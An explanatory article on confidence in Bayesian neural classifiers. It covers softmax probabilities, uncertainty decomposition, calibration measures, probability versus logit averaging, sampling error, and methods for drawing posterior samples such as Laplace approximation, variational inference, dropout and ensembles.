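# Predictive confidence in multi-class neural classifiers: averaging softmax probabilities over a posterior and scoring by the largest one

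## Classifiers, softmax probabilities and uncertainty about the weights

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or medical scans into healthy and diseased. It gives each class a probability, and people commonly read the largest as the classifier's confidence. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.93 and divides the other 0.07 among the remaining animals, its confidence is 93%. A hospital might let software handle the scans it classifies with confidence above some threshold and send the rest to a radiologist, which makes sense only if the software is right more often when its confidence is high.

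An ordinary network computes its probabilities from one set of weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian classifier averages the probabilities computed from many plausible sets of weights. Their confidence can differ quite a lot for the same input, especially when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

### From scores to probabilities

Write x for the input, C for the number of classes and θ for the weights. The network is a function f_θ that turns x into C real numbers, one per class, which researchers call logits. Logits can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

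softmax(z)_c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)]

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between the logits. Small changes in those gaps can have a large effect. For example, raising the top logit from 2 to 3 raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.84. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many of a classifier's high-confidence errors to the fast growth of the exponential.

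Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for each training example is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.105 (with natural logarithms) when p is 0.9, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the reported probabilities equal the true ones. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives an example of a loss without this property. Suppose three ordered classes, such as poor, fair and good, are equally likely for some input. Cross-entropy is lowest for a report of one third each, but a loss that counts the distance between the predicted and the actual class is lowest for a report of complete certainty in "fair". The choice of cross-entropy is therefore a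 large part of why softmax outputs can be read as probabilities, although the outputs of a network trained on limited data may still be some way from the true probabilities.

Confidence is then the largest entry in the reported distribution, max_c p(y = c | x). This is the usual definition, and Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) use it in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. Taken at face value, confidence is the probability that the top-ranked class is correct. With C classes, it is at most 1 and at least 1/C, since C probabilities all below 1/C would sum to less than 1. The minimum therefore depends on the number of classes. A confidence of 50% is the lowest possible with two classes, but fifty times the minimum with a hundred.

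### What a single network leaves out

There are two reasons to be unsure about a label. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not remove. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that even an expert with unlimited experience would think a cat and a dog equally likely. *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as what remains for someone who knows the true distribution of labels perfectly. A sharper photograph would still help, because it changes the input. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true distribution and which more data would reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% based on so little data that the estimate is unreliable.

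A single trained network cannot show how uncertain its probabilities are, because it has one setting of the weights, which gives one probability vector for each input. An output of 0.5 and 0.5 might reflect thousands of ambiguous training photographs, or it might be an accident of how the network extrapolates to a region where it had none. Haas and Hüllermeier conclude that the uncertainty of such a predictor is purely aleatoric. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, make the same point about softmax classifiers, whose output estimates the probability of each label but does not reflect how little data the estimate may rest on.

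### Averaging over the posterior

Bayesian inference deals with this by putting a probability distribution on the weights themselves. It starts from a prior, p(θ), which says how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero, which favours small weights. The training data D then reweight these settings according to Bayes' theorem:

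p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) p(θ)

The factor p(D|θ) is the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the training labels. The result, p(θ|D), is the posterior. It is narrow when only a small range of weights fits the data well and wide when many different settings fit about equally well. Nobody can compute it exactly for a modern network, so any posterior used in practice is an approximation.

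Standard training can be seen as an approximation to the same theory. It looks for the weights with the highest posterior probability, the "maximum a posteriori" or MAP estimate, and then treats them as certain. This is a point estimate, so it ignores the width of the posterior. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, argue that ignoring this width is the main cause of the extreme confidence that networks built from piecewise-linear units show far from their training data.

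The Bayesian alternative keeps the width and averages over it. The result is the predictive distribution:

p(y=c|x,D) = ∫ softmax(f_θ(x))_c p(θ|D) dθ

The probability of class c for the input x is the average of the softmax probabilities given to class c by all possible settings of the weights, with each setting counted in proportion to how plausible the training data make it. The formula uses the posterior only to weight this average, and Kristiadi and colleagues note that their version accepts any distribution over θ, whether or not it came from Bayes' theorem.

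The integral has no exact solution for a neural network. The simplest way round this is to draw a number of settings θ_1, …, θ_S from the (approximate) posterior, run the input through each of the S networks, and average the probability vectors:

p(y=c|x,D) ≈ (1/S) Σ_s softmax(f_θ_s(x))_c

Each network applies its softmax before the outputs are averaged, so the average is again a set of C probabilities that add up to one. The largest of these is the Bayesian classifier's confidence, which tends to be lower where the sampled networks disagree.

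Before deep learning, MacKay (1992) argued in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* that a classifier should output this kind of average over the posterior. MacKay proposed an approximation to the integral that takes little computation, described its effect as a "moderation" of the most probable network's outputs, and reported better performance with it.

### Can the two uncertainties be told apart?

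The averaged probabilities mix both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose there are two classes and two posterior samples. If one network outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the confidence is 50%. The average and confidence are the same if both networks output (0.5, 0.5), even though their predictions no longer conflict and each gives the two classes equal probability.

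Researchers usually try to separate the cases with Shannon entropy, H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. They take the entropy of the averaged distribution as the total uncertainty, the average of the individual networks' entropies as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part. In the example, the total is 0.69 in both cases. The networks that contradict each other have an entropy of 0.33 each, which leaves 0.37 for the epistemic part. For the networks that agree, the aleatoric part is 0.69 and the epistemic part is zero.

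The arithmetic is simple, but researchers disagree about what the two terms measure. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that the "aleatoric" term only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and that this estimate can be badly off when the training set is finite. Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty means. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one that assigns probability 1 to "yes" and one that assigns probability 1 to "no". The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain plausible.

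In practice the two estimates also move together. The same post cites a benchmark of twelve methods in which the rank correlation between them was at least 0.8 for every method and reached 0.999. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, saw something similar. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on a mixture of four fifths CIFAR-10 images and one fifth photographs of house numbers. The epistemic estimate rose along with the aleatoric one, and it was not systematically higher for the house numbers, where one would most expect it to be. The two terms are still useful for explaining why averaging might help, but it would be a mistake to treat the computed split as a measurement of two separate things, and the confidence score does not need the split.

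### Inputs from somewhere else

The house numbers in that experiment are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they come from a different source than the training data. Aldomà and colleagues review work that distinguishes two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but keep their labels, as with a cat photographed in fog. In semantic shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. A house number shown to an animal classifier fits this distinction less neatly, since no label on the list is correct.

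Softmax has no entry for "none of these", so the probabilities over the known classes must add up to one whatever the input is. The output that comes closest to representing ignorance is a uniform one, with confidence 1/C for C classes. Networks often give unfamiliar inputs higher confidence than this. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its confidence averaged 91%, compared with a minimum of 10% for ten digits.

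### How researchers score confidence

Some measures need inputs with known labels. One is the negative log-likelihood, which is the cross-entropy again, averaged over test data the network did not train on. Lower is better, and a single confident mistake can raise it a lot.

A classifier is calibrated if its predictions made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier is from this. It sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. An early version, in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), used ten bins and dealt with two-class problems. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) recounts that the usual practice for more classes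 became to bin predictions by their largest probability and ignore the others.

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a toy example with nine images of cats, dogs and toads. Sorting the nine confidences into five equal bins leaves the lowest two empty. The other three look like this:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
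| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.6875 | 0.750 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The ECE is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.200) / 9, or about 0.104. A perfectly calibrated classifier would score 0. Most of the error comes from the top bin, where the classifier is overconfident. It is slightly underconfident in the middle bin, which also adds to the ECE.

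A well-known weakness of the measure is that it depends on the number of bins. Using ten bins instead of five would raise the error for these nine predictions to about 0.18, if the confidence of exactly 0.70 goes in the lower of its two possible bins. A low score also does not imply a useful classifier. Pavlovic points out that if seven images in ten show cats, a model that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero.

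Other measures assess how well confidence separates familiar inputs from out-of-distribution ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The false positive rate at 95% true positives is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass a confidence threshold set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Mean maximum confidence is the average confidence over a dataset, and it should be low on unfamiliar data.

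These measures can give very different impressions of the same network. The digit classifier that averaged 91% confidence on noise had an AUROC of 90%, because its confidence on real digits was usually higher still. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, report all three measures for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. Its mean maximum confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on the house numbers, and its AUROC was 85%. But at the threshold that 95% of the CIFAR-10 images passed, 78% of the house numbers also passed.

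## How averaging changes the probabilities

### The Monte Carlo average

Averaging the softmax outputs of S posterior samples gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the predictive distribution, so called because the samples are drawn at random. This takes little more code than a loop around an ordinary classifier, but about S times as much computation. For example, *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies* (Mohan and Scaife, 2025) uses 200 draws for each prediction.

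Suppose a classifier has to choose between cat, dog and rabbit, and three posterior samples give these probabilities for one photograph:

| | Cat | Dog | Rabbit | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Sample 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Sample 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The averaged classifier chooses "cat" with 50% confidence. As in the earlier two-class example, the average does not show that the networks disagree, since three networks that all gave (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would have the same average. Someone betting on the label of this one photograph should accept the same odds in both cases. But the disagreement matters for other decisions, such as whether to collect more training photographs, which would probably help more if the networks contradict each other.

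Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, shows 100 posterior samples for each of two CIFAR-10 images that the averaged classifier got wrong. For an image of an airplane, most samples strongly favoured "automobile", though one gave "airplane" a probability of about 0.34. For an image of an automobile, "truck" came top in the most samples, with "automobile" close behind. Manchingal argues that averaging can suppress useful information, and prefers to compare models using the separate samples. The first case is not very convincing, since nobody could have known that the one differing sample was closer to the truth. The second is a better example of a predicted label hiding how close two classes were, although the averaged probabilities should still show that both were plausible.

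### Why the average is less confident than its samples

The three networks in the table have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which average 0.733. The confidence of the averaged distribution is only 0.5. It can never be higher than the average of the individual confidences, and the proof is short. Write p_s,c for the probability that sample s gives to class c, and let k be the class with the largest average probability. Then

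max_c [(1/S) Σ_s p_s,c] = (1/S) Σ_s p_s,k ≤ (1/S) Σ_s max_c p_s,c

The inequality holds because the probability a network gives to class k cannot exceed that network's largest probability. The two sides are equal exactly when every sample has k as its top class, alone or in a tie. In the table, only the second sample fails this condition, with 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". Dividing that difference of 0.7 by the three samples gives the whole gap between 0.733 and 0.5.

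Disagreement among the sampled networks lowers the confidence of their averaged prediction below their average confidence only if they disagree about which class is most likely. For example, if two networks output (0.95, 0.05) and (0.55, 0.45), the confidence of their average is 0.75, the same as the average of their confidences. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive the same gap, the average largest probability minus the largest average probability, as the expected reduction in a classifier's error rate if it learned which sampled distribution was the true one. They also point out that the probabilities themselves can still be very uncertain when the gap is zero.

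The inequality relates the average only to the samples that went into it, so it does not imply that averaging always gives lower confidence than the point estimate. The two classifiers may also choose different classes. If sample 2 in the table were the point estimate, it would choose "dog" where the average chooses "cat".

Averaging can change the top class even when the point estimate lies exactly in the middle of the samples. Suppose the point estimate's logits for cat, dog and rabbit are 1, 0.8 and 0, which softmax turns into (0.46, 0.37, 0.17). Now take two posterior samples that differ from it only in the logit for "dog", one 3 higher and the other 3 lower. They give (0.06, 0.92, 0.02) and (0.71, 0.03, 0.26), and their average is (0.38, 0.48, 0.14). The averaged classifier chooses "dog" with 48% confidence, while the point estimate chose "cat" with 46%. They differ because softmax is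 not linear. Raising the logit for "dog" by 3 adds 0.55 to its probability, but lowering it by 3 subtracts only 0.35. With only two classes, symmetric scatter like this cannot change the top class.

### Averaging logits instead

One could also average the logits and apply softmax once at the end. This gives a different answer, and it is easy to work out what it amounts to. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every class:

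log softmax(z)_c = z_c − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same constant to every class's logit does not change the softmax output. As *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) explains, averaging logits is therefore equivalent to averaging log-probabilities, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. The geometric means usually do not sum to one, so the final softmax rescales them so that they do.

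For "cat" in the table, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.356. For "dog" it is 0.126, and for "rabbit" 0.131. Dividing each by their sum, 0.613, gives about (0.58, 0.21, 0.21). Confidence in "cat" rises from 50% to 58%, and "dog" is no longer clearly second. A single small factor makes a product much smaller, so the 0.8 from sample 2 counts for much less when the other two networks give "dog" only 0.05.

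Researchers have used the geometric mean partly because it can take very little computation. Hinton (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, describes dropout, a training method that switches off each hidden unit at random with probability one half. A network with N hidden units contains 2^N possible sub-networks. If the network has a single hidden layer, running it once with the hidden units' outgoing weights halved gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of the sub-networks' predictions. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) compared the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean over all 2^20 (about a million) sub-networks on seven tasks. Their test errors never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points.

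The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging logits can affect confidence more than test error, which depends only on the top class. Njieutcheu Tassi (2024), in *Monte Carlo Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, compared the two methods on an ensemble of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 90.15% with both, but average confidence was 83.5% with probability averaging and 87.9% with logit averaging. On noisy images the difference in confidence was much larger, roughly 50% against 85%. Njieutcheu Tassi argues that noise can produce large logits, and a network with large logits dominates the logit average. Softmax limits this effect because each network can contribute at most 1 to the sum for any class.

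Logit averaging does not always raise confidence. In the example with logits 1, 0.8 and 0, the two samples' logits average back to those of the point estimate, so the confidence is 46% rather than 48%. More seriously, whenever the logits scatter symmetrically around those of the point estimate, averaging enough of them reproduces the point estimate's output, and the width of the posterior has no effect. This happens, for example, with a Gaussian distribution over the final layer's weights, centred on the trained values, because the logits are linear in those weights.

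The Bayesian integral averages probabilities rather than logits because it applies the law of total probability. Suppose exactly one setting of the weights is right, and the posterior gives each setting's chance of being that one. The overall probability of "cat" is then the sum of its probabilities under each setting, weighted by those chances.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule for combining two sources' answers to a yes/no question is correct. A weighted average of probabilities is correct when the sources describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. Averaging log-odds, the two-class version of averaging logits, is correct when, for example, both sources repeat the same evidence. If the sources have independent evidence and the same prior, the correct rule is to multiply their odds and adjust for the prior. Posterior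 samples best fit the case of alternatives, since they are rival settings of the same weights.

Averaging also minimises the expected cross-entropy loss if each of the S networks is equally likely to be the right one. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, recall that the ordinary average is the distribution q with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p_s‖q) from the samples. This divergence is the extra loss expected from reporting q when the labels follow p_s. The normalised geometric mean minimises the average divergence in the other direction, KL(q‖p_s), which is an expectation under the reported distribution rather than under one that might be true.

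These arguments assume that the posterior weights the alternatives sensibly, so they do not guarantee better results on every test set. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined networks that each used only sound or only video from CREMA-D, a collection of clips of actors expressing emotions. Averaging logits was more accurate than averaging probabilities for every ensemble size from two to eight, though calibrating the networks before averaging their probabilities closed part of the gap. But sound and video provide partly separate evidence about the same clip. This is closer to the case where multiplying odds is correct, and multiplying odds ranks the classes in the same order as averaging logits. The result is therefore weak evidence about posterior samples of one network, which all receive the same input.

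### What averaging guarantees for the log score

The log score of a prediction is its cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. If the true class is y, then

log[(1/S) Σ_s p_s,y] ≥ (1/S) Σ_s log p_s,y

The log score of the averaged prediction is at least as good as the mean log score of the samples. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm is concave (its graph bends downwards), and the value of a concave function at an average is at least the average of its values. In the table, if the photograph shows a cat, the averaged prediction scores log 0.5 = −0.69, while the three networks score −0.11, −2.30 and −0.69, with a mean of −1.03. If it shows a dog, the averaged prediction scores −1.20 against a mean of −2.07, and if it shows a rabbit, −1.61 against −2.03. The inequality holds for any true label, even if the samples come from a poor approximation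 to the posterior.

This guarantee is still fairly modest. Sample 1 scores much better than the average if the photograph does show a cat. The point estimate may also be better than a typical posterior sample, because it was trained to fit the data well, so the average can beat the samples' mean score without beating the point estimate.

Logit averaging has the same guarantee. In the example, the geometric means add up to only 0.613, so rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the log score 0.49 above the samples' mean, whichever class is correct. The scores are −0.54 for a cat, −1.58 for a dog and −1.54 for a rabbit. Logit averaging therefore scores better than probability averaging if the photograph shows a cat or, by a very small margin, a rabbit, but worse if it shows a dog.

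Razafindralambo and colleagues treat the geometric mean and the ordinary mean as power means of order 0 and 1. They prove that the guarantee holds for every order from 0 to 1 and fails for some predictions at any other order. In their tests on ensembles of ten networks, the best log scores came from orders of 0.3 to 0.5 on images of skin lesions and 0.6 to 1 on film reviews, but around 1.4 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Neither the geometric nor the ordinary mean was consistently better.

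Adding more samples also improves the log score on average. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, prove this for any convex loss, including cross-entropy, provided the order of the samples does not matter. Leaving out each of S predictions in turn gives S averages of S − 1 predictions, and the mean of these is the full average. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the full average is therefore at most the mean loss of the leave-one-out averages.

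Averaging more predictions is not guaranteed to improve accuracy, because the error rate is not a convex loss. Mattei and Garreau trained a network with dropout to tell melanomas from a benign skin condition, and averaged the predictions of randomly drawn sub-networks. As they added more sub-networks, cross-entropy fell steadily but accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that an average over infinitely many sub-networks would classify correctly, and fell on the others, where an average over a few sometimes gets the right answer by luck.

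### Sampling error and bias

A finite number of draws gives only an estimate of the average over the whole posterior. The estimated probability of each class is the mean of S independent numbers between 0 and 1, which cannot have a standard deviation above 1/2. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the exact average, is therefore at most 1/(2√S). This bound is 0.11 for 20 draws and 0.05 for 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

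These are worst cases, which occur only when half the posterior gives a class probability 1 and the other half gives it probability 0. If the probability varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.1, a hundred samples give a standard error of 0.01. In the table, the three probabilities for "cat" have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the standard error is about 0.23 and the 50% confidence is a very rough estimate. Drawing more samples reduces only this kind of error and doesn't correct a poor approximation to the posterior.

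The estimated confidence also tends to be too high. Each class's estimated probability is right on average, but taking the largest one favours classes whose estimates happened to come out high in the draw. In symbols, E[max_c p̂_c] ≥ max_c E[p̂_c], where p̂_c is the estimate for class c and E is the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. This is the earlier inequality for the maximum, applied to repeated estimates instead of individual networks.

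In an extreme case with two classes, half the posterior gives one class a probability of 100%, and the other half gives the other class 100%. The exact confidence is 50%, but a single draw always gives 100%. The estimate averages 59% with 20 draws and 54% with 100. Mattei and Garreau's theorem covers this case too. Because the maximum is a convex function, the expected confidence can only fall or stay the same as the number of samples grows. The bias is negligible when one class is far ahead, since that class then has the highest average probability in almost every repetition. It is largest when classes are nearly tied, which makes low confidence a less reliable warning sign.

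Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, used 1,000 CIFAR-100 test images to check how often a smaller number of posterior draws gave the same top class as a separate set of 1,000 draws. With 30 draws, the two agreed on 98.4% of the images. Reaching 99.8% agreement took 136 draws.

Most of those draws went to images that did not need them. Denoodt and Hess therefore propose to stop sampling once the lower bound on the leading class's probability is above the upper bound for every other class. This also reached 99.8% agreement, with an average of 48.6 draws per image. Half the images needed 24 or fewer, but about a tenth were still undecided at the limit of 200. Inputs whose top classes are nearly tied take the most draws. In a simulation, an input whose leading class had a true average of 0.75 took 13 draws to settle, while one with averages of 0.46,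 0.44 and 0.10 was still undecided after 400.

Getting the top class right is easier than getting its probability right, but a user who acts on a confidence threshold needs an accurate probability. Denoodt and Hess also give a stopping rule for thresholds, but their experiments cover only the choice of class. In *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024), predictive performance levelled off at about 50 samples for ViT-Base, a large image classifier. A much smaller four-layer network needed about 1,000 samples with one approximation to the posterior and 5,000 with another, although in the second case going from 1,000 to 5,000 brought very little improvement. A sample size that is enough for one network and posterior may therefore be far too small for another.

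## Where the posterior samples come from

Training normally produces one network, but the average needs many. The method that takes the least computing starts with the finished network and estimates how far its weights could move without making the fit to the training data much worse. Other methods fit a distribution over the weights during training, train several networks from scratch, or simulate a long walk through the possible weights. The extra computing ranges from about half a minute to the equivalent of several hundred thousand training runs.

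### Gaussians around one solution

The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, around the trained weights θ_MAP:

p(θ|D) ≈ N(θ_MAP, Σ), where Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss (the cross-entropy summed over all training examples) at the trained weights. I is the identity matrix, and σ₀² is the variance of a Gaussian prior centred on zero. For a single weight, the variance is 1/(h + 1/σ₀²), where h is the curvature of the loss. If the prior variance is 1 and the loss curves sharply, with h = 99, the weight's variance is 0.01. If the weight doesn't affect the training loss, h is 0 and the variance stays at 1. Each posterior sample is the trained weights plus random noise with covariance Σ.

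The prior variance therefore controls how much the samples differ where the training data do not constrain the weights. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, implies a value for it, but practitioners often tune it separately after training. Kristiadi and colleagues prove, for two-class networks and an approximate version of the average, that confidence falls as σ₀² rises and approaches the point estimate's confidence as σ₀² goes to zero. A very large value would also lower confidence on familiar inputs, where the classifier is usually right. A common compromise is to choose the value with the best log-likelihood on validation data, but this does not account for inputs far from the training set. Kristiadi and colleagues instead looked for a value that also gave high entropy on images of random noise, so their classifiers' confidence on unfamiliar inputs is partly a result of tuning.

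The full Hessian of a modern network is far too large to use. ResNet-18, the image classifier in the CIFAR-10 experiments, has about 11 million weights, so its covariance matrix would have more than 10¹⁴ entries. A diagonal approximation keeps only a variance for each weight. A Kronecker-factored approximation builds each layer's covariance from two much smaller matrices, preserving some of the correlations within the layer. Last-layer Laplace fixes all the weights before the final layer, which leaves only about 5,000 uncertain weights in ResNet-18.

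Restricting the uncertainty to the last layer also makes predictions much cheaper. The earlier layers produce the same output for every sample, so they need to run only once per input. Kristiadi and colleagues measured these times on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Fitting the posterior (seconds) | Predicting the test set (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | none | 1.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 23.0 | 1.7 |
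| Diagonal Laplace, all layers | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace, all layers | 78.1 | 151.0 |

The two all-layer versions used 20 samples. Twenty runs of the point estimate would take only 24 seconds, so most of the 151 seconds was probably spent generating millions of random weights.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which Maddox and colleagues proposed in 2019, fits a Gaussian to the path of the optimiser instead of using the curvature of the loss. After ordinary training, SWAG keeps running the optimiser at a fairly high learning rate and records snapshots of the weights. The average of the snapshots becomes the centre of the Gaussian, and their scatter gives the covariance. Each set of weights sampled from the Gaussian needs a full run of the network. The scatter depends on the learning rate as well as the shape of the posterior, so it is only a rough guide to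 how uncertain the weights are.

### Fitting a distribution during training

Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior. The most common choice is the "mean-field" Gaussian family, which gives each weight its own mean and standard deviation and treats the weights as independent. Training then maximises

E_q[log p(D|θ)] − KL(q‖p(θ))

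The first term is the average log-likelihood of networks drawn from q. The second subtracts a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior. Each weight in a sample is its mean plus its standard deviation times a standard Gaussian random number. The method stores twice as many numbers as an ordinary network, and a prediction with S samples takes S full runs of the network.

Bayes by Backprop, a standard form of variational inference, adjusts the means and standard deviations of the weights by ordinary gradient descent. A newer form, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), estimates the curvature of the loss from how the gradient changes when the weights are slightly and randomly perturbed, and uses that curvature to set the standard deviations. Mohan and Scaife used IVON to train a network that classifies images of radio galaxies, which took 25 minutes. Bayes by Backprop had taken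 40 minutes, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much more exact method, had taken seven days. The test errors were 3.1%, 3.9% and 4.2% respectively, but IVON's varied by about 1.5 percentage points between runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that mean-field inference can overestimate uncertainty on familiar inputs, although textbooks usually warn that it underestimates uncertainty. For example, if a linear model has two inputs that are always equal in the training data, the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. If the exact posterior has a variance of 0.01 in the direction of the sum and 1 in the direction of the difference, the closest mean-field fit has a variance of about 0.02 in both directions, because independent Gaussians cannot represent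 the tilted shape. This variance is fifty times too small for the difference but twice too large for the sum, and only the sum affects predictions on inputs like those in the training set.

Odgers and colleagues prove that in linear regression with the same prior variance for every weight, the expected variance on such inputs is never too low. With many inputs, the overestimate can be so large that the training data hardly reduce the variance. They do not prove this for softmax classifiers, but the same mechanism would make a classifier less confident than it should be about ordinary test images.

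### Do dropout and ensembles count?

Monte Carlo dropout takes a network trained with dropout and keeps randomly switching off units during prediction. Each run uses a different random selection of units, which counts as one sample. The method needs no extra fitting, only S runs per prediction. The runs can be done in parallel, though *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that small devices may lack the capacity.

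Gal and Ghahramani, who proposed the method in 2016, argued that dropout training is a form of variational inference. The family q is unusual because each weight is either at its trained value or at zero. According to *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), the dropout loss matches the variational objective if the prior satisfies a particular condition. On this view, the random sub-networks are samples from an approximate posterior, just as draws from a fitted Gaussian are.

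Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that the method is essentially non-Bayesian. The user sets the dropout rate by hand, often to get the best accuracy, and the selections depend only on that rate. They are therefore as random after a million training examples as after ten, whereas a posterior should narrow as data accumulate. Le Folgoc and colleagues instead interpret dropout as a point estimate in a different model, whose prior sets weights to zero at random. They also fitted a regression model with ten weights to data from a known function, and the true weights were not among the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings that dropout allowed. This second objection matters less for prediction, because any finite set of networks is likely to miss the exact truth and their average may still be accurate.

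A more practical problem is that dropout's uncertainty may not rise where training data is missing. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted small networks to points on a curve with a gap in the middle. A Bayesian network with sampled weights and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model that puts a distribution directly on functions) both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's uncertainty stayed roughly constant. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts gave a pattern closer to that of the Bayesian models. These were toy regression problems with a fixed dropout rate, so they show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is in large classifiers.

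A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starts, with each trained network serving as one sample. Ten samples therefore take ten times as much computation to train and run as one network, and ten times as much storage. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) describes the usual objection that the trained weights come from an ad hoc procedure rather than from Bayes' theorem. How often a particular solution appears depends on where the random starts lead the optimiser, and this frequency need not match the solution's share of the posterior.

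The same paper defends ensembles through empirical Bayes, in which the data also determine the prior. The prior that makes the training labels most probable puts all its weight on the best-fitting networks, and the posterior is then identical to this prior. An ensemble of best-fitting networks would therefore be an exact posterior. But so would a single best-fitting network, so this argument alone doesn't explain why several are better than one. Another defence is that an ensemble should count as an approximation if its predictions are close to the true Bayesian average. Researchers can test whether they are, at least for small networks.

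### One solution or several

The posterior of a neural network usually has many separate peaks. Laplace, SWAG and mean-field inference place a single Gaussian around one of them, so all their samples are close to one trained network. A deep ensemble takes one network from each of several regions but does not represent the uncertainty around each. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) combines the two approaches by fitting a local posterior around every member after training. Each sample is then drawn by choosing a member at random and drawing weights from the posterior around it.

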